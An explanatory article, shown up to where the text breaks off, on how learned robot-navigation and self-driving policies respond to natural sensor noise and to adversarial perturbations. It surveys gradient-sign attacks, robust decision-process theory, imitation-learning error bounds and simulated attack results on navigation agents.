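# Robustness of learned robot navigation and self-driving to deliberate attack and natural noise

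## How robots and cars learn to navigate, and where noise enters

In learned navigation, a machine finds its way using a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that engineers have tuned on recorded data or by trial and error. Some delivery robots and drones work this way, as do Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving cars. All of them act on sensor readings, which can be wrong because of fog, a dirty lens or a slipping wheel, or because someone has tampered with them. Robustness is how well the machine keeps doing its job when its readings are wrong.

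A small wheeled robot that has to cross a room and stop at a doorway might carry a camera and a laser scanner (lidar), which measures distances by sending out light and detecting what bounces back. Several times a second, the robot's computer feeds a camera image and a sweep of distances to a neural network, which turns them into a motor command, such as half a meter per second, bearing slightly left. The robot moves, and the cycle repeats with a new image and new distances. One of the oldest machines in the field, a 1989 road vehicle called ALVINN, worked much like this. Its network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 intermediate units and put out a steering direction (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*).

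Errors can enter at every point of that cycle. Sensors can fail when low sun washes out the image or the laser passes straight through a glass door. Different sensors fail in different weather, which is why the robotaxi company Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), argues for combining cameras and lidar with radar, which still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. Perception can fail even when the sensor reading is good, as when the network mistakes a dark rug for a hole in the floor. The robot also keeps a state estimate, a running guess at where it is and how fast it is moving. Many robots base part of that guess on odometry, a count of wheel turns that drifts when a wheel slips. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, noted that some navigation research assumed perfect odometry and asked researchers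 to state that assumption whenever they made it.

Delay also causes error, even when every measurement is correct. With a lag of a fifth of a second, a robot moving at half a meter per second acts on a picture taken 10 centimeters back; for a car at 50 kilometers per hour, the distance is almost 3 meters. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said of objects that appear from behind a parked car, "Milliseconds really matter." Errors can also enter at actuation, when the command is right but the wheels don't follow it because the tiles are wet or a motor is worn. Finally, the scene itself can mislead the network, as when a printed pattern is taped to the wall, even if the camera works flawlessly.

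Because the robot's movement determines what it sees next, an error affects later steps too. A small push to the left gives the robot an unfamiliar view of the room, which the network handles badly, so the next command is worse. The robot can also recover, since one spoiled image matters little if the next ten are good. An open-loop test, which runs the network on recorded data, misses both effects. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video replay in which the surrounding traffic ignores whatever the car does. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), a conference talk, that a network's open-loop performance might look amazing and still not translate into good driving. A closed-loop test, in which each action changes what the system observes next, therefore gives stronger evidence about noise.

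### Learning from reward and learning from examples

The state, s, is the full situation, including where the robot really is, where the furniture is, and how fast everything is moving. The robot never has all of that information. It receives an observation, here one image and one sweep of distances, and chooses an action, a, here a motor command. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network in this field. The reward is a number that the designers attach to each step, such as a small bonus for progress toward the doorway or a large penalty for hitting a table.

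The value Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the step the robot is about to take, r₁ is the reward for the step after it, and so on. E is the average over all random outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the only reward is 10 points for reaching the doorway, and γ is 0.9. If driving forward gets the robot there on its second step, that action's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If turning left first gets it there on the fourth step, that action's value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that picks the action with the higher value drives forward.

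In reinforcement learning, the network starts with no knowledge of the task and improves by trial and error, adjusting itself to collect more reward. When the policy is a neural network, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action, but *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that training often takes millions of interactions, and on a real street some of those would be collisions. Training therefore mostly takes place in simulators, and the finished policy then has to work with cameras, floors and weather that differ from the simulated ones. The designers also have to combine safety, comfort, speed and the traffic code into a single number, and a policy can score well on that number while driving badly.

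In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings to copy an expert, usually a human driver. This is cheaper and safer than training with a reward, but good drivers rarely end up half off the road, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back on. When the policy makes a small mistake, it reaches situations it never saw in training, does worse there, and drifts further away. Xu and colleagues list this problem, called covariate shift, among the main limits of the method. Noise can start the same drift by pushing the policy off the recorded path. In one remedy, dataset aggregation (DAgger), the learner drives, an expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and the answers are added to the training data.

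### One network or a chain of modules

The other large design choice is how much of the job a single network does. Traditional systems divide the job among a chain of modules. Kapse lists five: sensing, perception, prediction of what others will do, path planning, and control of the wheels. Engineers can inspect what passes between modules, which makes faults easier to trace. But an error in an early module carries through to later ones. If the perception module gets the color of a traffic light wrong, the planner may choose a path that would be sensible for that color but leads to a collision. Information is also lost between modules. A perception module that passes on only a labeled box around each object discards the rest of the picture, along with its uncertainty about what it detected.

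An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network that runs from sensor readings to steering and is trained as a whole. Elluswamy said Tesla's reasons for switching included the loss of information between perception and planning, and that some trade-offs are very hard to write as rules, such as whether to swing into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Engineers can no longer inspect the intermediate results between stages. They can recover some of this ability by having the same network also produce a map of nearby objects or an explanation in words, though Elluswamy called these outputs auxiliary, since only the control actions matter in the car.

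The contrast is less sharp in practice. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not whether it has separate parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in between. One learned component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, a second reasons more slowly about unusual scenes, and a third predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Training signals pass back through the whole system. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. To fool such a car, an attacker must mislead both the driving network and the checking layer, though the same false reading may mislead both.

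Most cars that steer themselves on public roads do not learn by reinforcement learning alone. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the common recipe as imitation of competent human drivers, followed by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated. Tesla fits that description. Its *Article 39* page, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". The April 2026 release notes for version 14.3 of Tesla's software, reprinted by Electrek, mention an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage. Waymo also combines real driving data with reinforcement learning in a simulator to train its driving system.

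This affects which laboratory findings apply to these cars. Results about how an image network reacts to altered pixels are relevant to all of them, because they all pass camera images through neural networks. Results that depend on the reward, or on a policy that learned everything by trial and error, are much weaker evidence. A small robot with one camera and nothing to check its decisions is also a poor stand-in for a Waymo car with three kinds of sensor and a checking layer, or for a consumer Tesla, whose driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

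### Errors by chance and errors by design

Natural noise is error that nobody designed, such as glare, blur, a failing sensor or a slipping wheel. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input or the surroundings that somebody chose because it makes the policy fail. The size of an error is a poor guide to which kind it is. Thick fog changes nearly every pixel in an image by a large amount, while an attack may be too faint for a person to see. Natural noise can also be the same from moment to moment, as when a cracked lens spoils every frame in the same way, but the position of the crack is unrelated to the network's weaknesses.

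To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change they assume the attacker can make to each input. Most measure it with the l-infinity norm, the largest single change anywhere in the input. Cameras commonly record brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the scale. The small driving network tested in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) takes in color images of 160 by 48 pixels, which gives the attacker 23,040 numbers to adjust. A laser scanner needs a separate budget in centimeters, and natural noise such as fog isn't limited by any budget.

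The standard recipe for spending the budget is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the original input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer for it. θ (theta) is the network's parameters, the numbers set by training. J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each of these values is positive or negative, and η (eta) is the resulting perturbation, which the attacker adds to x. A policy trained on reward has no labeled correct answers, so an attacker can use the action the policy would choose without the attack as y, and push the policy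 away from that action.

A three-pixel example shows why this works. If the gradient values are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.01 and the budget is 8, the method brightens the first and third pixels by 8 and darkens the second by 8, which raises the loss by roughly 8 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.01) = 5.68. If the signs were chosen at random, the loss would sometimes rise and sometimes fall, with an average change of about zero. In a real image, thousands of small changes add up under attack but largely cancel under random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a large network's classification of a photograph with a perturbation about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. With a much larger budget, a quarter of the brightness range, they made a network that reads handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

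The method treats the loss as linear near x, which is only approximately true of a deep network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed for speed, with no guarantee of finding the best attack. A version that takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one works better. A network that withstands the one-step version may still be fooled by the multi-step one.

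Adversarial training means training a network on inputs altered to make it err, which amounts to minimizing the worst loss an attacker could cause with changes of a limited size. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network this way, its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. This gave almost no protection against attack, with error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. These results come from a small classifier of still images, so they are only indirect evidence about robot navigation.

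How much an attacker can do also depends on their access to the network. This access is part of the threat model, which defines what an attacker can see, know and change. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the network and compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker must either work from the network's outputs or build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it carries over. Keeping a network's parameters secret makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because perturbations often carry over to some degree. Images that Goodfellow and colleagues built against their original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and images built against the trained one fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

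### Scoring a trip

To find out whether noise or an attack has harmed a policy, researchers compare its results with its nominal performance, which is how well it does when nothing is perturbed. For indoor robots, the simplest score is the success rate, the share of trips that reach the goal. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the robot should signal when it has finished, so that passing the goal by chance doesn't count, and that it should then be within twice its body width of the target. They measured that distance along the shortest walkable route, because a robot can be close to the target in a straight line but on the other side of a wall.

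They also proposed SPL, success weighted by path length, which gives less credit for detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trips, and Σ means the sum over all trips. For trip i, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the distance the robot traveled. For example, suppose a robot makes four trips, each with a shortest route of 10 meters. It drives 10 meters on the first, 12.5 on the second and 20 on the third, reaching the goal each time, and fails on the fourth. The trips score 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The success rate is 75%, and SPL is 2.3 / 4, or about 0.58.

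Both scores are still in use, but results are comparable only when the rules match. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), which covers robots that follow spoken or written directions, gives 3 meters as the typical maximum distance from the goal for success. Several of the 2018 test scenarios used 40 centimeters. SPL also ignores some behavior that matters for work on noise. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that it does not penalize turning in place, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that it does not penalize pausing. A robot can therefore get a perfect score even if a blurred camera makes it spin in place for a minute. It can also get a perfect score after scraping a table, so Anderson and colleagues encouraged researchers to report contacts with obstacles separately. Driving studies often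 count failures directly. Lechner and colleagues put each of their networks through 400 simulated drives and counted how often the car left the road.

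## Why small input errors can change what a learned policy does

Tiny changes to an image can add up to a wrong action, and one wrong action can lead to more. Theorists have studied both effects, mostly by asking how badly a policy could perform if every error were the worst possible.

### Many small changes add up

The simplest network has a single layer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The robot turns left if the sum is above zero and right if it is below. An attacker can change each input by at most 0.01, the perturbation budget ε. The best attack raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the sum the same way:

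worst-case shift = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0

Here wᵢ is the weight on input i. If chance picks the signs instead, about half of the changes push the sum up and the rest push it down. They rarely cancel exactly, and the typical size of what remains (its standard deviation) is

typical random shift = ε · √(Σwᵢ²) = 0.01 × √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 0.01

The attack shifts the sum 100 times as much as the random noise typically does, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs. If the sum were −0.4, the attack would make the robot turn left instead of right. Random noise would have to be 40 times larger to do the same even one time in six, and it would then change every input by 0.4, which on a camera image would look like heavy static.

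Goodfellow and colleagues, whose gradient sign method exploits this effect, showed that the worst-case shift in a single layer's output is ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight, where ε is the largest change allowed to any input. A camera with more pixels therefore lets an attacker shift the output further, unless the weights are proportionally smaller.

Many deep networks are close enough to linear for the square-root rule to hold. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of it for any classifier whose decision boundary, the surface in input space where the answer changes, is nearly flat. For an image made of d numbers, random noise must have about √d times the Euclidean length of the shortest successful attack to change the classifier's answer, which is roughly 400 times for the photographs they used. Franceschi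 (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, under several kinds of random noise.

An attacker doesn't need control of the whole image. If the attacker can change the input only within m randomly chosen directions out of d, the perturbation must be √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attack, compared with √d times for a single random direction. With 1% of the directions, it must be 10 times as long, which may still be too faint to notice. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four combinations of network and image collection, using 1,000 images for each, and the average length needed was within about 10% of the prediction. They also changed a network's answer with a perturbation made entirely of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". All of these networks label still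 images, so the results apply to steering only by analogy.

The square-root rule explains why a camera's faint electronic noise rarely matters when an equally faint attack does. It poorly predicts the effect of glare or fog, which change neighboring pixels together. In the example above, brightening every input by 0.01 has no effect if exactly half of the weights are positive. If 60% are positive, it shifts the sum by 0.2, which is 20 times the typical random shift. Fog also changes pixels by far more than 0.01. Natural noise like this can therefore do serious damage without being designed to, because it is large and patterned.

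Real networks can also be less vulnerable than the example. Their weights are unequal, and if only 100 of the 10,000 inputs mattered, the gap between attack and random noise would shrink from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network can in principle give a constant answer around every training image while still telling the images apart, which a single layer cannot do. But ordinary training doesn't optimize for this, and engineers favor nearly linear components because they are easier to train.

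### Errors build up over a trip

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much covariate shift, the drift into unfamiliar situations that follows a mistake, can cost a policy that copies an expert. Let p be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in the situations the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps in a trip. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

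J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²p

where J is the expected total cost of a trip, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would be only Tp, or 0.1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the squared term in the bound. Suppose that the robot never recovers from its first mistake, so every later step also costs 1. A mistake on the first step then costs 100, and a mistake on the last step costs 1. The robot has about a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps, and the average cost per trip is about 4.9. That is about half the bound, but almost 50 times the cost of isolated mistakes. About nine trips in ten have no mistakes, and the rest cost about 50 on average.

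How close a real robot comes to the bound depends on whether it can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave a second bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTp

Here p is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. In a wide corridor, u might be 3, which limits the extra cost to 0.3. At the top of a staircase, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to 10. The DAgger method is designed to keep p low, but noise or an attack can take the robot to places it never reached during training.

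Noise increases the danger by raising the error rate p. If glare raises p from 0.001 to 0.01, the first bound rises from 10 to 100, the value for a policy that fails at every step.

The performance gap between a learned policy and the expert doesn't have to grow with the square of the trip length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved that the gap grows only in proportion to the trip length when the policy is trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to the expert's action. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the same network is used at every step, and that this network can match the expert exactly. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, their learned policies did no worse relative to the expert as the task got longer.

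The theory is less encouraging for steering angles and motor speeds. A policy can match an expert's choice between "left" and "right" exactly, but its steering angle will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that would settle down if left alone. In the proof, the recordings are consistent with two systems, and the corrections that steady one destabilize the other. The learner can't tell which system it is in, so whatever it learns from the recordings goes wrong in one of them. The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. In simulations of a system built to be hard in this way, sending no commands eventually gave smaller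 errors than any of the learned policies.

Feedback from the surroundings can absorb small errors or amplify them, depending on whether the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades with time. Suppose that noise pushes a car 1 millimeter sideways at every step, and that the car's own corrections remove 10% of its distance from the lane center each time. The car then never gets more than 1 centimeter off center. If the corrections overshoot so that the distance grows by 10% per step instead, the same noise puts the car about 1.2 meters off after 50 steps.

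Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices prevent errors from growing exponentially. If the machine is stable by itself, the policy can choose several actions at once and carry them out without using new observations. This breaks the feedback loop through which errors grow, although it lets one false image determine several commands in a row. If the machine is stable only under the expert's control, engineers can add random disturbances while the expert is driving, so that the recordings show how to correct them. The results on exponential growth describe the worst system in a family, and an ordinary robot on a flat floor may behave much better.

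### Uncertain surroundings and disturbed actions

The standard mathematical model of a task like navigation is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that an action taken in one state will lead to each possible next state. In robust versions, an imagined opponent can change one part of the process within set limits, and the aim is to find the policy that performs best under the worst such change. The opponent may represent a real attacker or things the designers don't know.

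Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, let the opponent choose the transition probabilities from a set. The value of a state is then

V(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′) · [r + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and r is the reward for the step. For each action a, the opponent picks the probabilities P that give the action its lowest value. The policy then picks the action for which this lowest value is highest.

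This model suits a floor whose grip is uncertain. Suppose a shortcut across wet tiles earns 10 points if the wheels grip and 0 if they slip, while a detour always earns 8.5. If the designers assume a 10% chance of slipping, the shortcut earns 9 points on average and the robot takes it. If they know only that the chance is between 5% and 20%, the shortcut's worst-case average is 8, so the robust policy takes the detour. If the true chance is 10%, the robust policy earns half a point less per trip, on average, than it would have by taking the shortcut.

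The robust problem need not be much harder to solve than the ordinary one. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui gave an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the standard method. Results of this kind rely on a condition called rectangularity. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which the opponent picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. Some optimal policy then always takes the same action in the same state. This form is pessimistic, because the opponent can make every tile as slippery as possible just when the robot reaches it, even if one cleaning left the whole floor equally wet.

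Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, objected that designers often have no clear way to choose the set of probabilities. They instead let the opponent interfere with the robot's actions in one of two ways. In the first model, the opponent takes over completely with probability α at each step, like a sudden shove or a brief motor fault. This model is a special case of the robust process above, and it always has an optimal policy that doesn't need randomness. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave a learning algorithm for a version with trips of fixed length, and proved that it needs close to the minimum possible amount of experience.

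In the second model, the opponent blends its own action into every command, so the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the policy's action and b is the opponent's. With α at 0.1, if the policy commands 0.5 meters per second forward and the opponent commands the same speed in reverse, the robot moves forward at 0.4 meters per second. Tessler and colleagues compared this to a constant opposing force, such as the drag from a load that makes the robot heavier than expected. A worn motor has a similar effect. The best policy against this opponent may have to choose its actions at random, because an opponent who can predict the command can prepare the most harmful response.

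### False observations

In both kinds of model the policy knows the true state, so neither covers a false camera image. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) covers this case with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each true state s, the opponent can show the policy any state from a set B(s), such as all positions within a satellite receiver's margin of error. The policy acts on the state it is shown, but the robot moves from its true state. This matches an attacker who alters camera images and also gives a worst case for ordinary sensor error.

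An example with a robot at one of two junctions shows why this problem is harder. The goal is to the left at junction A and to the right at junction B. The robot earns 1 point for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one. The table gives the expected score of three policies when the observation is always correct, when an attacker can make either junction look like the other, and when random noise does so 10% of the time.

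| Policy | True observation | Attacker can swap | 10% random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 1 at either junction | 0 at either junction | 0.9 at either junction |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 at either junction | 0.5 at either junction | 0.5 at either junction |
| Always turn left | 1 at A, 0 at B | 1 at A, 0 at B | 1 at A, 0 at B |

Under attack, the coin toss scores higher at both junctions than trusting the observation does. Always turning left does even better at junction A, where it scores 1, but no policy is best at both junctions. Suppose a policy turns left with probability x when it sees A and with probability y when it sees B. The attacker can reduce the policy's score at A to the smaller of x and y, and its score at B to 1 minus the larger. These two scores add up to at most 1, so a policy that scores above 1/2 at one junction must score below 1/2 at the other.

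In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is always best from every state, and it never needs to choose at random. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither is guaranteed under attack, using an example with three states and rewards that continue indefinitely. The policy that is best without an attack is worth 100 from every state, but 0 under attack. Choosing actions by coin toss is worth 50 with or without the attack. Of the policies that always take the same action, one is worth 0 from one state and 100 from the other two, while the other is worth about 33 from each.

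They also proved a limit on how much value an attack can take away:

maxₛ [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ C · maxₛ max_ŝ D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

C = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R

V(s) is the policy's value without an attack, and Ṽ(s) is its value under the worst attack. The false state ŝ can be any state in B(s), and R is the size of the largest possible reward. D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in s and in ŝ, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If a false image changes the chance of driving forward from 90% to 87% and the chance of turning left from 10% to 13%, D is 0.03. A policy that reacts almost identically to every image the attacker could show it is therefore safe from large losses. Researchers have turned this idea into a training penalty.

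The bound is a weak numerical guarantee. With a discount γ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can collect at most 100 points, but C is 19,802. A distance of 0.03 therefore gives a limit of 594 points, which is uninformative because it exceeds the 100-point maximum. The bound is informative only below a distance of about 0.005. C is so large because of its squared term, which corresponds to T² in Ross and Bagnell's bound, since a discount of 0.99 amounts to looking about 100 steps ahead. For a deterministic policy, the distance is 1 if any allowed image changes its action even slightly. Tighter guarantees require calculations on a particular network.

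The bound also limits only the performance lost to the attack. A policy that chooses actions by coin toss loses none, because it ignores its observations, but it navigates badly.

### What worst-case theory leaves out

These models ignore how likely an error is, so hardening a robot against the worst case can make it worse at handling everyday noise. In the two-junction example, a designer worried about an attacker would choose the coin toss, which scores 0.5. If observations are instead swapped at random 10% of the time, trusting the observation scores 0.9, and it remains the better choice as long as swaps happen less than half the time. A partially observable Markov decision process, in which each observation has a fixed probability in each state, is a better fit for glare and sensor faults with known frequencies.

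The models also simplify both the robot and the attacker. Zhang and colleagues' results on optimal policies apply to policies that react only to the current observation. A robot that remembers passing a staircase a moment ago, or that checks its camera against a laser scanner, may detect that something is wrong. The attacker in their model can choose a new false image for each state. In practice, the attacker would have to break into the robot's computer and compute a new perturbation at every step. In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023) considered this unrealistic for indoor navigation and modeled a single perturbation that stays the same in every frame, like a sticker on the lens. Their model is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary decision process with an altered policy, so the usual methods for estimating value still apply. It also covers natural faults such as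 a scratched or dirty lens.

An attacker can also change the environment itself, which a limit on pixel changes does not cover. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied an opponent who rearranges the surroundings before the task starts, for example by leaving an object on a counter. They measured the change by the number of items placed and allowed only arrangements that could also arise in normal use. In a simulated cooking game, such changes sharply reduced the rewards of trained policies. Every observation in that test was accurate, so a guarantee about false images would not have protected the policies.

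## Attacks on navigation policies in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can decide exactly what an attacker knows and controls, then repeat the same trip with and without the attack. Attackers in these experiments range from the strongest, who can read the network's parameters and alter every camera image, to the weakest, who can only drive another car nearby.

### Early attacks on video-game policies

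Researchers first attacked deep reinforcement learning policies in video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. The policies chose their moves from the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grayscale pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The attacker had white-box access and altered every screen with the fast gradient sign method. In many cases, a perturbation budget of 0.001 cut the average score over ten rounds of play by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, especially DQN, which estimates the value of every action and takes the one with the highest value.

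A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, so it disappears if the altered screen is saved in that format. An attacker could not make this change by tampering with a camera's 8-bit output and would have to alter the numbers later, inside the robot's computer.

Huang and colleagues also tested black-box attackers, who computed their perturbations on a substitute policy for the same game. These perturbations lowered scores substantially in most games, but did less damage than white-box ones, and even less when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm.

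In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) studied when an attacker should alter the frames seen by a policy playing Pong. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 per game, had little effect. Altering about 120 frames worked very well when the attacker chose moments at which the policy's value estimate was high because it was close to winning a point. The equivalent for a robot might be to attack at junctions rather than in corridors. However, this timing requires the value estimate, which a black-box attacker normally can't see.

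The attacker can also compute a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reuse it in between, which takes less computation and worked as well as computing one for every frame. Random noise had to be much larger to do similar harm, as the square-root rule suggests. The policy played almost normally with random noise of up to 0.02 and badly with noise of up to 0.05, while the attack worked at 0.001.

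### One perturbation for the whole trip

Ying and colleagues tested their sticker-on-the-lens attack on simulated indoor robots, which had up to 500 actions to reach a given point. They attacked publicly released policies trained by reinforcement learning, some using a color camera and some using a depth camera, which measures distances. The attacker had white-box access, recorded five trips, and computed a single pattern to add to every later image.

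The standard way to compute such a pattern treats the recorded images as unrelated photographs and makes the policy's preferred action less likely in all of them. This ignores the fact that some decisions matter more than others, and that the attacked robot ends up in different places. Ying and colleagues derived a gradient that takes both into account:

∇J(δ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Q(s,a) · ∇ log π(a | s + δ)]

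J(δ) is the expected total reward when the pattern δ is added to every image, and π(a | s + δ) is the probability that the policy chooses action a when it sees state s with the pattern added. E is the average over the situations that the attacked robot reaches, and Q is the value of each action under attack. The attacker adjusts δ to lower J, so actions that lead to large rewards affect the adjustment most. One version of the attack estimates Q from the rewards, while the other needs only a record of whether each trip reached the goal.

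The table gives success rates for the policies with a depth camera, in three collections of simulated buildings.

| Buildings | Trips | No attack | Standard pattern | Weighted by reward | Weighted by reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat test scenes | 100 | 93% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Gibson | 994 | 92% | 44% | 9% | 5% |
| Matterport3D | 495 | 80% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

With a color camera, attacks cut the success rates from 52%, 83% and 51% to at most 16%, 5% and 2%, whichever method the attacker used. More recorded trips also helped the attacker. With 15 trips instead of 5, the reward-weighted attack cut the depth policy's success rate in the test scenes to 16%, while the standard pattern left it at 49%.

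These results show that an attacker doesn't need to compute anything during the trip. How much the pattern's design matters is less clear, because the comparison did not include a random pattern of the same size. The budget limited the average size of the change, not the largest change to any pixel, so it isn't comparable with the budgets in the Atari tests.

### Small spots found by search

An attack can also change only a small part of the image. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) looked for sets of up to ten noisy spots, covering less than 10% of the image, that would make a small rover leave its track. The rover's network turns each camera image into a forward speed and a turning speed. The researchers wanted to find weaknesses before deployment, but an attacker could use the same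 method.

The search repeatedly adds, removes, moves or resizes a spot, and keeps the sets that change the steering most for the fewest altered pixels. It tries each set on 51 images that represent different parts of the track, because spots that change the steering on one image may have no effect on another. It places the spots using integrated gradients, an explanation method that requires white-box access and estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's output.

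The researchers ran the search 30 times and replayed the resulting sets in a simulator. In the median run, 70% of the sets drove the rover off the track. The figure was 57.5% without the explanation method, and 50% when the search also used only one image at a time. A baseline that placed spots at random and picked the best sets at the end reached 53.85%. Knowledge of the network's internals therefore made the attack more effective, but many sets drove the rover off the track without it.

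They then tried 60 of the sets on the physical rover, half of which had caused a failure in the simulator. Each set had two simulator runs, giving 120 comparisons. When the simulator predicted a failure, the real rover failed in 58 of 61 cases, a precision of 0.95. When it predicted a safe lap, the real rover still left the track in 28 of 59 cases. The simulator therefore predicted 58 of the 86 physical failures, a recall of 0.67. Part of the gap may come from the real track's tighter turns and from differences in light, friction and the camera.

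Sets that quickly drove the simulated rover off course usually did the same to the real one, and the failure times had a correlation of 0.62. A simulator like this one is useful for choosing which attacks to try on a real robot, but a safe simulated lap is poor evidence that an attack is harmless.

### Attackers who learn by trying

Some black-box attackers can try a change and watch what the robot does. *AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks policies that follow written directions through 11 simulated buildings. The attacker adds the same pattern to every image on a trip, then sees the probability the policy gave to each possible move and how the trip scored. The patterns are smooth areas of light and dark, like haze or dust on the lens. For each instruction, the attacker can replay the trip for up to 20 rounds, testing ten patterns per round and keeping and recombining those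 that do the most harm.

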